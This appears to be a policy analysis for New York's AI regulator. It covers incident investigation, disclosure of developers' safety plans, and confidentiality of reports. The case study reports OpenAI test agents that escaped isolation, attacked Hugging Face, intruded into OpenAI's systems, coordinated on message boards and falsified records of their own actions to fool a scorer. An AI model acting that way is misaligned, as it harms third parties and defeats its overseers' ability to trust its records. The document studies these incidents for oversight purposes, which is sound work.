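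The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and to events between 26 June and 13 July. It left out several matters that a regulator would want to know about:

- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it;
- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, including the agents' use of message boards since May;
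- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the security breach extended, including the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

The investigators therefore explained a good deal about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but could not say whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

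The evidence also had gaps. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the team had to estimate it. Some activity was missing because the agents' working environments had reset. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but could not rule it out. Regular copies to a separate system would have removed most of the doubt. A single copy made on 5 July, when OpenAI opened its first security investigation, would not have helped in investigating the later attack.

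### The model's own account as evidence

In an ordinary computer breach, investigators read automatically generated logs. An AI agent also leaves a written chain of reasoning, which can appear to explain why it acted. That reasoning is valuable, but investigators should treat it with more caution than a record of network traffic.

The agents at OpenAI found ways to falsify the record of their actions. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small, obvious tests of the technique, but METR could not rule out having missed subtler ones. The agents made little effort to alter their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. The reasoning was therefore probably more reliable than the record of actions in this case, but the next model may alter its reasoning too.

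This also matters legally, because the state laws count only deception of the developer. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a shorter account with the same title, writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and instead wanted to fool the scoring program. OpenAI could therefore argue that tricking an automatic scorer does not qualify. But the evidence for that motive is mostly what the models wrote, and a regulator should hesitate to accept a model's reasoning as proof that it had not tried to deceive anyone.

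People also cannot read this much evidence themselves. Three investigators with six days and 1,300 transcripts would each have had to read about 72 a day, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). METR delegated most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes that took the team some time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. One described an attempt to insert malicious code into a private project but did not make clear that the act was deceptive.

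GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The team did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. An investigator could reduce this risk by having another company's model repeat part of the analysis. If the developer refuses to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, an open-weight model running on the developer's own computers would be a reasonable substitute.

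The best check is against a record that the agent could not reach. For example, Hugging Face said it cut off the attackers on 13 July, and the transcripts supported that date. METR also picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. DIGIT could ask for a follow-up report to include both kinds of check and to note which conclusions rest only on the model's reasoning.

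### Who should investigate

| | Main strength | Main cost | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Fast, with full access and knowledge of its own systems | Takes engineers away from other work; outsiders may not believe the result | It may face penalties, lawsuits or lost sales |
| An outside investigator admitted by the developer | Can correct the developer's account and publish under its own name | Needs time to learn the systems, and may see only selected data | It relies on the developer for access and perhaps for future invitations |
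| A public body | Can compel evidence and choose its own questions | Needs legislation, money and scarce specialists | Officials may wish to protect the government's reputation or its relations with the industry |

The developer will always do the first part of the work, because someone has to stop the incident and save the logs within hours. For a minor event, the developer's own investigation is probably enough, but relying on it becomes a problem when the findings would embarrass the developer. OpenAI published a technical report on the same day as METR, and says it brought in outside advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Even so, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) drew attention to what the company had still not disclosed.

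Before its own investigation began, METR proposed that companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the most serious in depth. Its experience at OpenAI shows both the value and the limits of letting in an outsider. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it cut the number of verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning from over 100 to 30. METR states that, except where noted in the report, the redactions removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

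The investigators also write that they were aware a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and, to their credit, were open about this pressure. But investigators who did not need an invitation would not have faced it. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI, not METR, for the restrictive terms, and wanted neutral investigators to have "NTSB-level access", by law if companies would not grant it voluntarily.

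Johnson reports that some critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known research groups when they could hire established incident-response firms. Such firms know much more about tracing an intruder through a network, but they have less experience investigating why a model chose to intrude, which was the question METR examined. A serious incident needs both skills, and OpenAI used both.

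The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the independent federal agency that investigates air crashes in the United States. It can compel evidence, and it publishes a probable cause and recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone or write safety rules. Aircraft manufacturers and airlines supply engineers for the technical work, but the board keeps their lawyers and insurers out of the investigation. Because it aims to prevent the next accident, it leaves blame to the courts and the regulator.

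*New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a bill that Senator Ed Markey introduced in September 2026 to create a similar federal board. The board would have five members serving five-year terms, with no more than three from one party, and a staff of engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It could subpoena witnesses but would not assign fault or liability. Markey argued that the public cannot depend on "companies with little incentive to disclose their failures". In November, lawmakers from both parties also proposed a review board, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

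Markey's board would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face breach might not qualify because the company is a private host of AI models, though the board could examine it as a weakness in the AI supply chain. The visa applications reached a federal system, but no agent hacked it. The board could therefore miss many of the incidents that a safety regulator most wants to understand.

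The comparison with aviation has limits. The law requires airliners to carry flight recorders, whereas AI developers largely decide what to record. Crashes are also rare enough for a board to study each one, and many aviation engineers work outside the company under investigation. In AI, many of the people who understand the newest models work for the few companies that build them. A public board could borrow experts from the companies it investigates, as the NTSB does, but it would need enough specialists of its own to catch their mistakes.

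Developers can investigate minor incidents themselves, but independent investigators should examine serious ones, on terms that the developer does not control. A public board makes most sense for disasters and for incidents that involve several companies, where no single developer could supply all the evidence. New York would need new legislation to create such a board.

### What New York could require

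In a September 2026 policy brief, GovAI recommends that governments specify the data that developers must preserve, require more reliable attribution of agents' actions, and require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. GovAI notes that the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent external investigation.

The first recommendation is the most urgent because investigators can't recover logs that were deleted before they arrived. A rule could name the five kinds of record above, set a minimum retention period for each, and forbid deletion once staff suspect an incident. DIGIT may not have the power to do all of this. It could argue that a power to require reports includes a power to require the records behind them, but a developer would answer that storing data is neither reporting nor publication. A safer option would be for DIGIT to require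 each developer to report how long it keeps each kind of record, and to list in any follow-up report which records were missing and why. A company that had to report deleting transcripts after 30 days would have a good reason to keep them longer.

The victim of an attack needs to know which company's agent was responsible, which Hugging Face did not know at first, and the developer needs to know which of its agents took each action. A victim could identify the developer much sooner if every test agent used the internet only through a monitored gateway with a known address, as the federal practices recommend where agents need network access. This would not always work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, worked partly through a hacked account on another company's cloud service, which would have hidden their origin. A unique identifier for each agent, attached to its actions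 by a system outside its control, would solve much of the developer's problem of tracing actions to individual agents.

Independent investigation is the hardest of the three for DIGIT to require, because a developer would say that DIGIT was bringing back the yearly audit the legislature had dropped. But DIGIT could require the developer to report whether an outsider investigated, who chose the questions and dates, what data the investigator requested but did not get, and what the developer removed from the published version. METR disclosed most of this about its own work. Readers could then tell a real investigation from a brief visit, and companies would find it harder to advertise a brief visit as a real investigation.

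### Checking that the repairs happen

An investigation is of little use if the developer does not act on it. GovAI also recommends requiring developers to plan how they will fix failures, checking that they make the changes, and making sure the whole industry learns the lessons. DIGIT could do much of this through reporting alone. The developer would send a dated list of repairs with its follow-up report, then a short statement some months later on which repairs it had finished and how it had tested them. After the Hugging Face breach, the developer could have tested its repairs convincingly by putting agents back into the repaired environment, under close watch, to see whether they could still find one another.

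In 2025, the researcher Alejandro Ortega proposed a national-security incident regime for AI. Developers would notify a government agency of incidents, and the agency would help amend their safety and security procedures. Ortega drew on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and hazardous life-science research. His proposal goes further than accident investigation, in which the NTSB can only recommend changes. It would also prevent a company from choosing the cheapest repair when a stronger one would better protect the public.

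The main objection is that officials lack the expertise. An official who read about the Hugging Face breach might order OpenAI to test its agents without internet access. But OpenAI had already meant to isolate many of them, and they got out anyway, so the order would have changed very little despite looking firm. A company that followed bad official instructions could also blame the government for the next incident.

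The objection is a persuasive reason not to let officials design the repairs, at least while DIGIT is only starting to hire, but a much weaker reason not to let them question the developer's plan. An official doesn't need to know how to train a model to ask why a repair addresses the cause in the report, or to notice that the company promised the repair for March and hadn't finished it by June. DIGIT could begin with these checks and use outside specialists for difficult cases. The legislature would have to give DIGIT the power to order a change of procedure.

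## Which safety plans and protocols to hand over

An official who questions a developer's repairs after an incident needs to know what the developer had planned to do. If the plan required staff to disconnect any agent that reached the internet and nobody did, the company has a problem with discipline or training, but a plan that never considered that an agent might get out needs to be improved. The better reading of "sharing plans and protocols" in Section 1429 is that DIGIT could ask for such documents even from a developer that has never reported an incident.

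The table lists six kinds of document worth considering, roughly from least to most sensitive. The second column describes large frontier developers, since smaller ones do not have to write a framework.

| Document | What DIGIT gets under the Act | What a rule could add | Use before an incident | Use after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Whatever is on the company's website | A dated copy of every version | Notice when a company weakens a promise | Establish which promises applied on the day |
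| Unredacted framework | Nothing; the developer keeps the redacted text for five years | The full text, or a chance to read it on request | Judge whether the redactions are justified | Check conduct against thresholds the public cannot see |
| Incident-response plan | A general description in the framework | The working plan | See who has authority to stop an agent | Find the step that staff missed or the plan lacked |
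| Test procedures and results | Published summaries for each new model | Methods and detailed results | Have an expert repeat a test | See whether testing should have revealed the danger |
| Internal-use risk assessments | A confidential summary, normally every three months | The full assessment, or answers to fixed questions | Learn what unreleased models do and who supervises them | Compare the assessment with what the model did |
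| Security plan | A general description of how the company protects unreleased weights | The plan itself, or an inspection at the company | Very little, without specialist staff | Trace how thieves reached the weights |

### What the published framework is worth

If developers had to send DIGIT their published frameworks, the main benefit would be a dated official copy. A developer can revise its framework at any time, and the Act does not require it to keep the old version online. If an incident happened in March and the company rewrote its framework in April, the attorney general would need the March text to prove that the company had broken its own promises. A large developer can be penalized up to $1 million for a first violation of that kind and up to $3 million for each later one. But an official could collect the same evidence by saving a handful of web pages every week.

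A bigger problem is that many of these texts commit a company to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it did not mention the practice, to 100%, and a firm commitment earned more than a phrase like "we may consider". One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

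Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20% and Cohere 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a good deal using existing practices.

The researchers deliberately scored companies against an aspirational benchmark, and AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that aviation built up over decades. The scores also depend on judgement, and they measure whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, so a company could set a danger threshold uselessly high and still earn most of the points. The researchers work at SaferAI, an AI safety organisation that helped G42 write the framework that came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they scored.

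Even so, the wording that lowered companies' scores would also frustrate an official. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without giving a measurable definition. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts which elements appear in the same twelve companies' policies, so its results look more favorable. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, for example, and eight had conditions for halting development. But xAI's policy outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so xAI could use none of them without breaking its policy.

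Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may do more in private than it publishes. A company may also do less than it publishes. xAI's framework committed it to share evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests. The best reason to ask for more than the public text is that DIGIT could not tell from that text alone whether a company was careful but had published a thin document, or was careless but had published a well-written one.

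### How the redaction rules changed

The 2025 bill let developers withhold parts of their plans from the public but very little from the state. Under its text, recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), developers had to send the redacted safety and security protocol to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. If either asked for the full version, the developer could redact only what federal law required. The developer had to keep the unredacted copy for as long as the model was deployed and for five years afterwards.

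Under the final law, a developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The final law is stricter than the old version in one respect, because the published document must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the developer can without revealing the protected information. The developer must also keep the redacted text for five years, but no provision expressly entitles DIGIT to read it.

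Keeping the unredacted text for five years makes sense only if somebody might need it later, most obviously the attorney general in a lawsuit against a company that broke its framework. But the attorney general would have to suspect a violation before suing, and the evidence for it might be in the redacted passage. Suppose a company promises to stop using a model internally once it passes a certain score on a test, and redacts both the score and the test's name. After an incident, DIGIT would know that a limit existed but not whether the company had ignored it. With the full text and the test results, an official could check whether it had in a few minutes.

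DIGIT can reasonably argue that it may require the full text by rule. The Act permits redactions when a developer "publishes documents", and sending a document to a regulator is not publishing it. The Act also defines a framework as the developer's documented protocols, not as the version on its website, so a duty to transmit frameworks to DIGIT arguably covers all of the text. A developer would reply that the legislature took away officials' access in 2026 and would have restored it in plain words if it had wanted to, and a court might agree. DIGIT could lower that risk by asking for less, such as a numbered list of redactions with the legal ground for each, and the full wording of particular passages when it has a reason to want them.

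### The European and federal alternatives

European officials already receive more, because companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office their frameworks, which have to meet the Code's criteria, and a report on each model. The AI Office gets the framework unredacted, and a company may redact the model report only where national security law requires it. One useful item in the model report is a description of how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models" (quoted in Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). A company that has sent these documents to the AI Office could send them to New York with almost no extra work.

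*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026, goes further because it would regulate what the plans contain. Developers would file their frameworks with a federal regulator, which would publish them all in one catalogue. For each of five areas of risk, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, developers would have to explain how they test for the danger and why those tests are sufficient, and state which results trigger a response and when they notify the authorities.

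Government examiners would then assess whether the developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. ARI would eventually let accredited private firms help assess compliance, but never the quality of the framework.

| | 2025 bill | Final RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice | ARI blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What officials receive | The redacted protocol, and the full one on request | The published framework and confidential summaries on internal use | The framework and a report on each model | The framework, plus examinations of the company's models and practices |
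| Standard the plan must meet | Reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Ten topics, with no minimum quality | The Code's criteria, such as measurable tiers of risk | Minimum federal standards, reviewed on a fixed cycle |
| Status | Signed in December 2025; amendments signed in March 2026 replaced it | In force from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary to sign | Proposal |

Under New York's law, a company can have a weak framework and comply with it fully. The blueprint addresses this problem, which more filing cannot fix. But officials would have to know what an adequate plan looks like, and even the best features of twelve companies' frameworks combined scored only 54%. Early standards would contain mistakes. ARI's rule that safety margins may never fall from one cycle to the next would keep companies from backsliding, but it might also make a mistaken standard hard to remove.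 DIGIT cannot try the idea in any case, because section 1429 covers only reporting and publication.

### What the full text revealed at Anthropic

METR's autumn 2026 assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research shows how much difference an unredacted document can make. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

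Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the things METR saw but could not describe publicly included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public can read METR's conclusions but cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

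METR also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes from both versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

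Since 1.97 is less than 2, the public sentence was defensible. But an official who read only that sentence would have had little reason to follow up, whereas the private version would have justified a phone call the same day. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also concludes that they had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A regulator would want the full text for that kind of judgement.

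Anthropic's reason for the redactions justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold it from DIGIT, which does not build models, provided that DIGIT can keep it confidential. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report, and suggests that Congress subpoena the company to see the rest.

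The case also shows how much time and expertise an office like DIGIT would need to read the full text. METR spent roughly 27 person-weeks on one question at one company, using people who already knew the subject. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain about it. An official who was simply sent the same pages might draw no conclusion, or a wrong one.

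Even an unredacted report can also leave out evidence it relies on. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, the company did not ask it to comment on any specific redactions. Yet METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, including its internal tests of AI research ability and a survey on the use of its models. A rule requiring only the unredacted report might not have covered any of this evidence. DIGIT should therefore also ask for a list of the internal documents a report relies on, so that it knows what else it could request.

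An official who has read the full text can describe the redactions to the public without revealing what they hide. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR had received the unredacted version, and its review summarized the redactions. DIGIT could do the same in a sentence or two, for example by confirming that a framework's redacted passages contain only network details and would not change a reader's view of the plan.

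### The working documents

Incident-response plans are the best place for DIGIT to start. They are usually short, and an official needs no expertise in machine learning to check whether a plan names someone who can shut down an agent at any hour, or whether it sets out how engineers should report anything odd. After the Hugging Face breach, DIGIT could have asked which step of OpenAI's plan should have got the May warnings to the managers who needed them. If there was no such step, adding one would be an obvious and easy fix.

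It is harder to decide whether developers should hand over their test procedures. The 2025 bill would have required them to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, and to keep the records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The final law requires only published summaries of the assessments and their results. With the detailed records, an outside expert could have found out whether a reassuring result came from a safe model or a weak test. But detailed tests for biological weapons may themselves contain dangerous information, and a test loses much of its value if its questions leak into a model's training data. DIGIT could ask for a dated list of tests and scores, and request the full method only for tests that are relevant to an incident or a doubtful claim.

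Assessments of internal use matter most when a company's strongest models are ones it has not released. Charnock and colleagues, whose paper dates from April 2026, point out that California and the EU require information on internal use without specifying what a company should disclose. They propose questions in four categories: what the internal models can do, what the company uses them for, which safeguards apply, and how the company governs their use. If a regulator can ask for only a few things, they would give priority to these:

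- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
- how the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones;
- what safeguards apply to the internal models;
- what share of the changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how.

The last item is especially useful because it is a number. If the share fell from 80% to 20% in a year, DIGIT would see human oversight shrinking without needing to understand the code. The paper recommends a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's internal use changes significantly. The 90-day interval fits well with New York's quarterly summaries. Most companies would publish a general version and send the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

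The weak point is verification, since Charnock and colleagues concede that an outsider without access to the models can hardly confirm what a company reports. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because the reports leave a written record that others can later use against them. That seems optimistic when an honest answer might delay a valuable product. More reassuringly, they mention in passing that METR has produced a joint risk report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which let it examine the strongest models they use internally. The paper does not say how much staff and time its proposals would require from developers, although it expects most of the burden to come at the start.

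Security plans are the only kind of document that DIGIT should not routinely collect. A description of how a company trains its models to behave gives an attacker little help, but Charnock and colleagues warn that details of particular monitoring systems could expose weaknesses to thieves, or to a model trying to evade its monitors. DIGIT also has nobody who could improve a security plan. After a theft of model weights, it could ask for the part of the plan that failed, which the company should have replaced by then.

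### Would plans get worse if officials could read them?

Handing over plans lets officials compare what a company did with what it said it would do. The attorney general can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, but that power is of little use if nobody can establish what the framework required. The comparison also helps where no law has been broken, because finding where the company departed from its plan is often the quickest way to find what caused the incident.

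Sending DIGIT a copy of the published framework would hardly increase a company's incentive to write a vaguer plan. Anyone can already read the text, and from January both California and New York can penalise a company for departing from it. Companies have also weakened their plans when no state law required a framework. Stelling and colleagues note that a draft of xAI's framework contained specific thresholds, which the company had removed by the time it published the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests.

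The objection is much stronger for working documents, which are useful because engineers write them for one another. If an incident-response plan might become evidence in a lawsuit, a lawyer will edit it, and the next engineer on duty will have worse instructions. This fear is reasonable because the Act defines a framework so broadly that a court might count a working protocol as part of it. DIGIT could state by rule that a document does not become part of the framework merely because a developer files it. It could also ask for the documents staff use, with their dates, rather than new ones written for the state.

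Some critics also worry that a filed plan will look like an approved one. A company could tell customers that its safety plan is "on file with New York", or argue in court that the state had seen the plan and raised no concerns. Neither claim should help it much legally, because the Act does not provide for approval of plans and its duties do not relieve anyone of duties under other laws. A company that advertised an approval it did not have might also break the Act's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. ARI expressly provides that no examination creates immunity or a presumption against liability, and DIGIT could print a similar notice on every receipt.

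The effect on DIGIT is harder to prevent. Officials who read a plan in March and said nothing may be reluctant to call it inadequate after a disaster in June, because people would ask why they had kept quiet. DIGIT could reduce this reluctance by recording, when each plan arrives, whether anyone has reviewed it and what they checked for. A note that an official had checked only the contact details would be less embarrassing later than no note at all.

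### Who would read them

DIGIT hired its first full-time employee only in September, as Spangler reported, so some of the plans it receives might go unread. An unread plan is worse than no plan if the public assumes that somebody has checked it. The risk depends on the document. The twelve frameworks that SaferAI studied total more than 100 pages, which one official could read in a few days, and comparing new versions with old ones would take less time. A set of incident-response plans would be manageable too. Full test results and the evidence behind internal-use assessments would overwhelm a small office, judging by METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, so DIGIT should request them only for a particular purpose until it has more staff.

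New York is building technical expertise elsewhere. In November 2026 Governor Hochul announced the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which will be based at Binghamton University and use computing power from the state's Empire AI initiative (News 12, *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems*, 2026). Its researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure and whether they can be manipulated, produce dangerous results or compromise privacy (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026). Shanklin (*New York will independently test AI models*, 2026) describes the aim as checking companies' work instead of taking their word for it.

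The centre would be well suited to review the technical parts of frameworks. If a company relies on a particular test to show that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon, the centre's researchers could judge whether the test would detect the danger, and repeat it on the released model. DIGIT's own staff could check the parts that don't need a laboratory, such as whether the company has carried out its yearly review or dropped a commitment without announcing it.

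For this to work, the centre needs access to both the documents and the models. The Act lets DIGIT pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies but does not mention frameworks or plans, so a rule for collecting them should also settle whether the centre may read them. Access to the models is harder to arrange, because the Act gives no state body a right to test them. The centre can examine products already on sale, but it would need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, as METR did.

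## Protecting reports and deciding who may see them

If researchers at the new centre may read safety plans, a leak could come from them as well as from DIGIT. A competitor might then learn how a company trains or tests its models. An attacker might learn which server was unmonitored and exploit it before the company fixes the problem. A plaintiff or prosecutor might learn what the company's engineers knew and when.

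Exemptions from the public-records law help keep reports from competitors and attackers, but they offer very little protection in lawsuits, because someone who sues a company can demand documents from it through the court.

### What New York's law protects

New York's Freedom of Information Law (article six of the Public Officers Law) lets anyone request a state agency's records. A New York appeals court reaffirmed in 2025 that the public may see a record unless one of a few narrow exceptions applies. A company that sends DIGIT a document therefore needs to know which exception covers it.

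In the New York State Senate's text, subdivision 6 of section 1422 exempts any report of a critical safety incident submitted under that section. The exemption does not depend on who submitted the report, so it should also cover one from an engineer or a member of the public.

Subdivision 6 also exempts reports assessing the risks of internal use, but it cites the wrong section. It refers to assessments under section 1421, and the official text of that section, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), contains no duty to send an assessment to anyone. That duty is in section 1422. California's law, which New York followed closely, has the duty in its transparency section, so New York's drafters apparently moved it and forgot to update the cross-reference. A court would probably overlook the error, since section 1422 also requires DIGIT to let companies submit these summaries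 confidentially. But a newspaper seeking the summaries could argue that the exemption doesn't cover them, and the legislature could prevent this by correcting the section number.

Subdivision 2 requires DIGIT to take "all reasonable precautions" so that only authorised staff see reports on internal use, but there is no matching requirement for incident reports, which may be just as sensitive. Subdivision 5 lets DIGIT pass both kinds of document to other government bodies, and exempts "any report" that it passes on. A court would probably take that phrase to mean only the reports that the subdivision has just mentioned. Read literally, though, it would also protect an otherwise unprotected document as soon as DIGIT sent it to another agency.

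DIGIT would ask for follow-up reports and safety plans under section 1429, which has no confidentiality clause at all.

| Document | Does subdivision 6 name it? | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report | Yes | Exempt |
| Amended report under section 1422 | Not separately | Almost certainly exempt |
| Summary of an internal-use assessment | Yes, with the wrong section number | Probably exempt |
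| Follow-up report that a new rule requires | No | Uncertain, and dependent on how the rule describes it |
| Periodic list of near misses | No | Open, except for passages that a general exemption covers |
| Safety plans, test procedures and unredacted frameworks | No | The same |

### The general exemptions, and what a rule could fix

The general exemptions would protect some of the material in the last two rows. Public.Law's copy of *N.Y. Public Officers Law Section 87* exempts trade secrets, commercial information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position, and certain records compiled for law enforcement. New York's courts have held that a genuine trade secret is exempt even without proof of competitive injury. The section also covers records whose release could endanger someone's life, or the security of computer systems belonging to an agency or to an organisation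 that has shared information with it.

A detailed test for biological weapons would probably qualify for protection on several grounds, and so would a map of a company's network. An incident-response plan is less certain to qualify, because a list of who may shut down an agent is unlikely to be a trade secret. The passage a company most wants to hide may have no protection. For example, a follow-up report might state that engineers saw the agents' messages in May and nobody acted. That statement would embarrass the company, but it would not help a competitor or an attacker.

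DIGIT also could not refuse a request by declaring all safety plans confidential. The statute, as reprinted in a New York State Senate bill to amend it, requires a "particularized and specific justification" for a refusal and bars refusals based only on the type of record. An official would have to review each plan and decide which passages to withhold.

DIGIT cannot solve this by adding an exemption to its rule, because only a state or federal statute can create one. But it can define a follow-up report as an amended report under section 1422, which would bring the report much closer to the wording of subdivision 6. A requester could reply that the duty really came from section 1429, but DIGIT would have the better argument, because the document would still be a report of a critical safety incident. This definition would not help with a list of lesser events.

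The rule could also forbid DIGIT to publish a company's report except in stated circumstances, such as an urgent danger to the public. An exemption generally permits an agency to withhold a record but does not forbid it to release one, so an exemption alone gives a company no firm assurance that a future director will not publish its report.

For plans, DIGIT could use a procedure its parent department already has. The Department of Financial Services' rule *Trade secret/competitive harm exemption* lets a company ask for protection when it submits a record, if it gives its reasons in writing. State law then requires the agency to keep the material apart from its other records until someone decides whether to protect it. Another department's rule, *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 19 § 80.6*, allows the same request for information about critical infrastructure. DIGIT could put both requests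 on its form as checkboxes beside each passage.

The most reliable way to protect a security plan is for officials to read it at the company's office and leave it there. DIGIT would then probably have no copy for anyone to request, although the officials' notes would be state records.

The legislature could settle nearly all of this by extending subdivision 6 to any document a developer must submit under section 1429. DIGIT should recommend that change before it starts collecting working documents in bulk.

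### California's protections

Under California's SB 53, the state's public-records law does not apply to incident reports, internal-use assessments, or reports from employees who warn of catastrophic risk. New York has no counterpart to the last category. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) notes that both California's attorney general and its Office of Emergency Services may forward incident and employee reports.

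California is a little more protective when officials share a report, because they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, whereas DIGIT "may consider" them. California also limits access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. It doesn't expressly protect follow-up reports or working plans either, but this matters less there because its officials have no general power to demand them.

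### Keeping the material safe

A legal exemption does not protect reports from theft. If every large developer sent DIGIT an account of what had gone wrong in its systems, DIGIT would hold a record of weaknesses across developers that no single company has, and foreign intelligence services would want it.

DIGIT should therefore begin by limiting who can open each report. Subdivision 2 already requires this for internal use, and DIGIT could apply the same standard to everything it receives without waiting for a rule. Each report would have a short list of named readers, and the system would record each time one of them opened it. For example, the official who checks whether reports arrive on time needs the dates but not the technical description of an attack.

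Companies also need a safe way to send the material. DIGIT's portal requires a login, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). That is a reasonable start, but a company could also encrypt its most sensitive files separately and give the key only to the officials who will read them, so that a stolen portal password would not be enough. Officials who want an AI tool to sort the reports should run it on the state's own computers, because they might otherwise send one developer's secrets to another developer's servers.

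A form that divides the report into two parts can reduce the damage from a leak. The main report would contain what most readers need, such as the dates, the harm, the general cause and the repairs. A separate annex would hold network addresses, the exact commands an agent used, and any flaw the company had not yet fixed. If DIGIT decided to warn another state, it could send the main report the same afternoon and withhold the annex, without needing a lawyer to edit the document first.

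Annexes should also have deletion dates. The commands behind an attack are useful while investigators are checking the repairs, but afterwards keeping them is mostly a risk. DIGIT could delete an annex two years after it confirms the repairs, unless a lawsuit or investigation requires it, and keep the main report for much longer so that it can compare incidents over time. New York agencies may destroy records only under schedules that the State Archives approves, so DIGIT should get a schedule approved before the first annex arrives.

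### How a report could be used in court

The RAISE Act gives private people no right to sue over violations. Bot Mutiny points out that this bar applies only to claims under the Act. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) adds that the Act does not limit anyone's rights or remedies under existing law.

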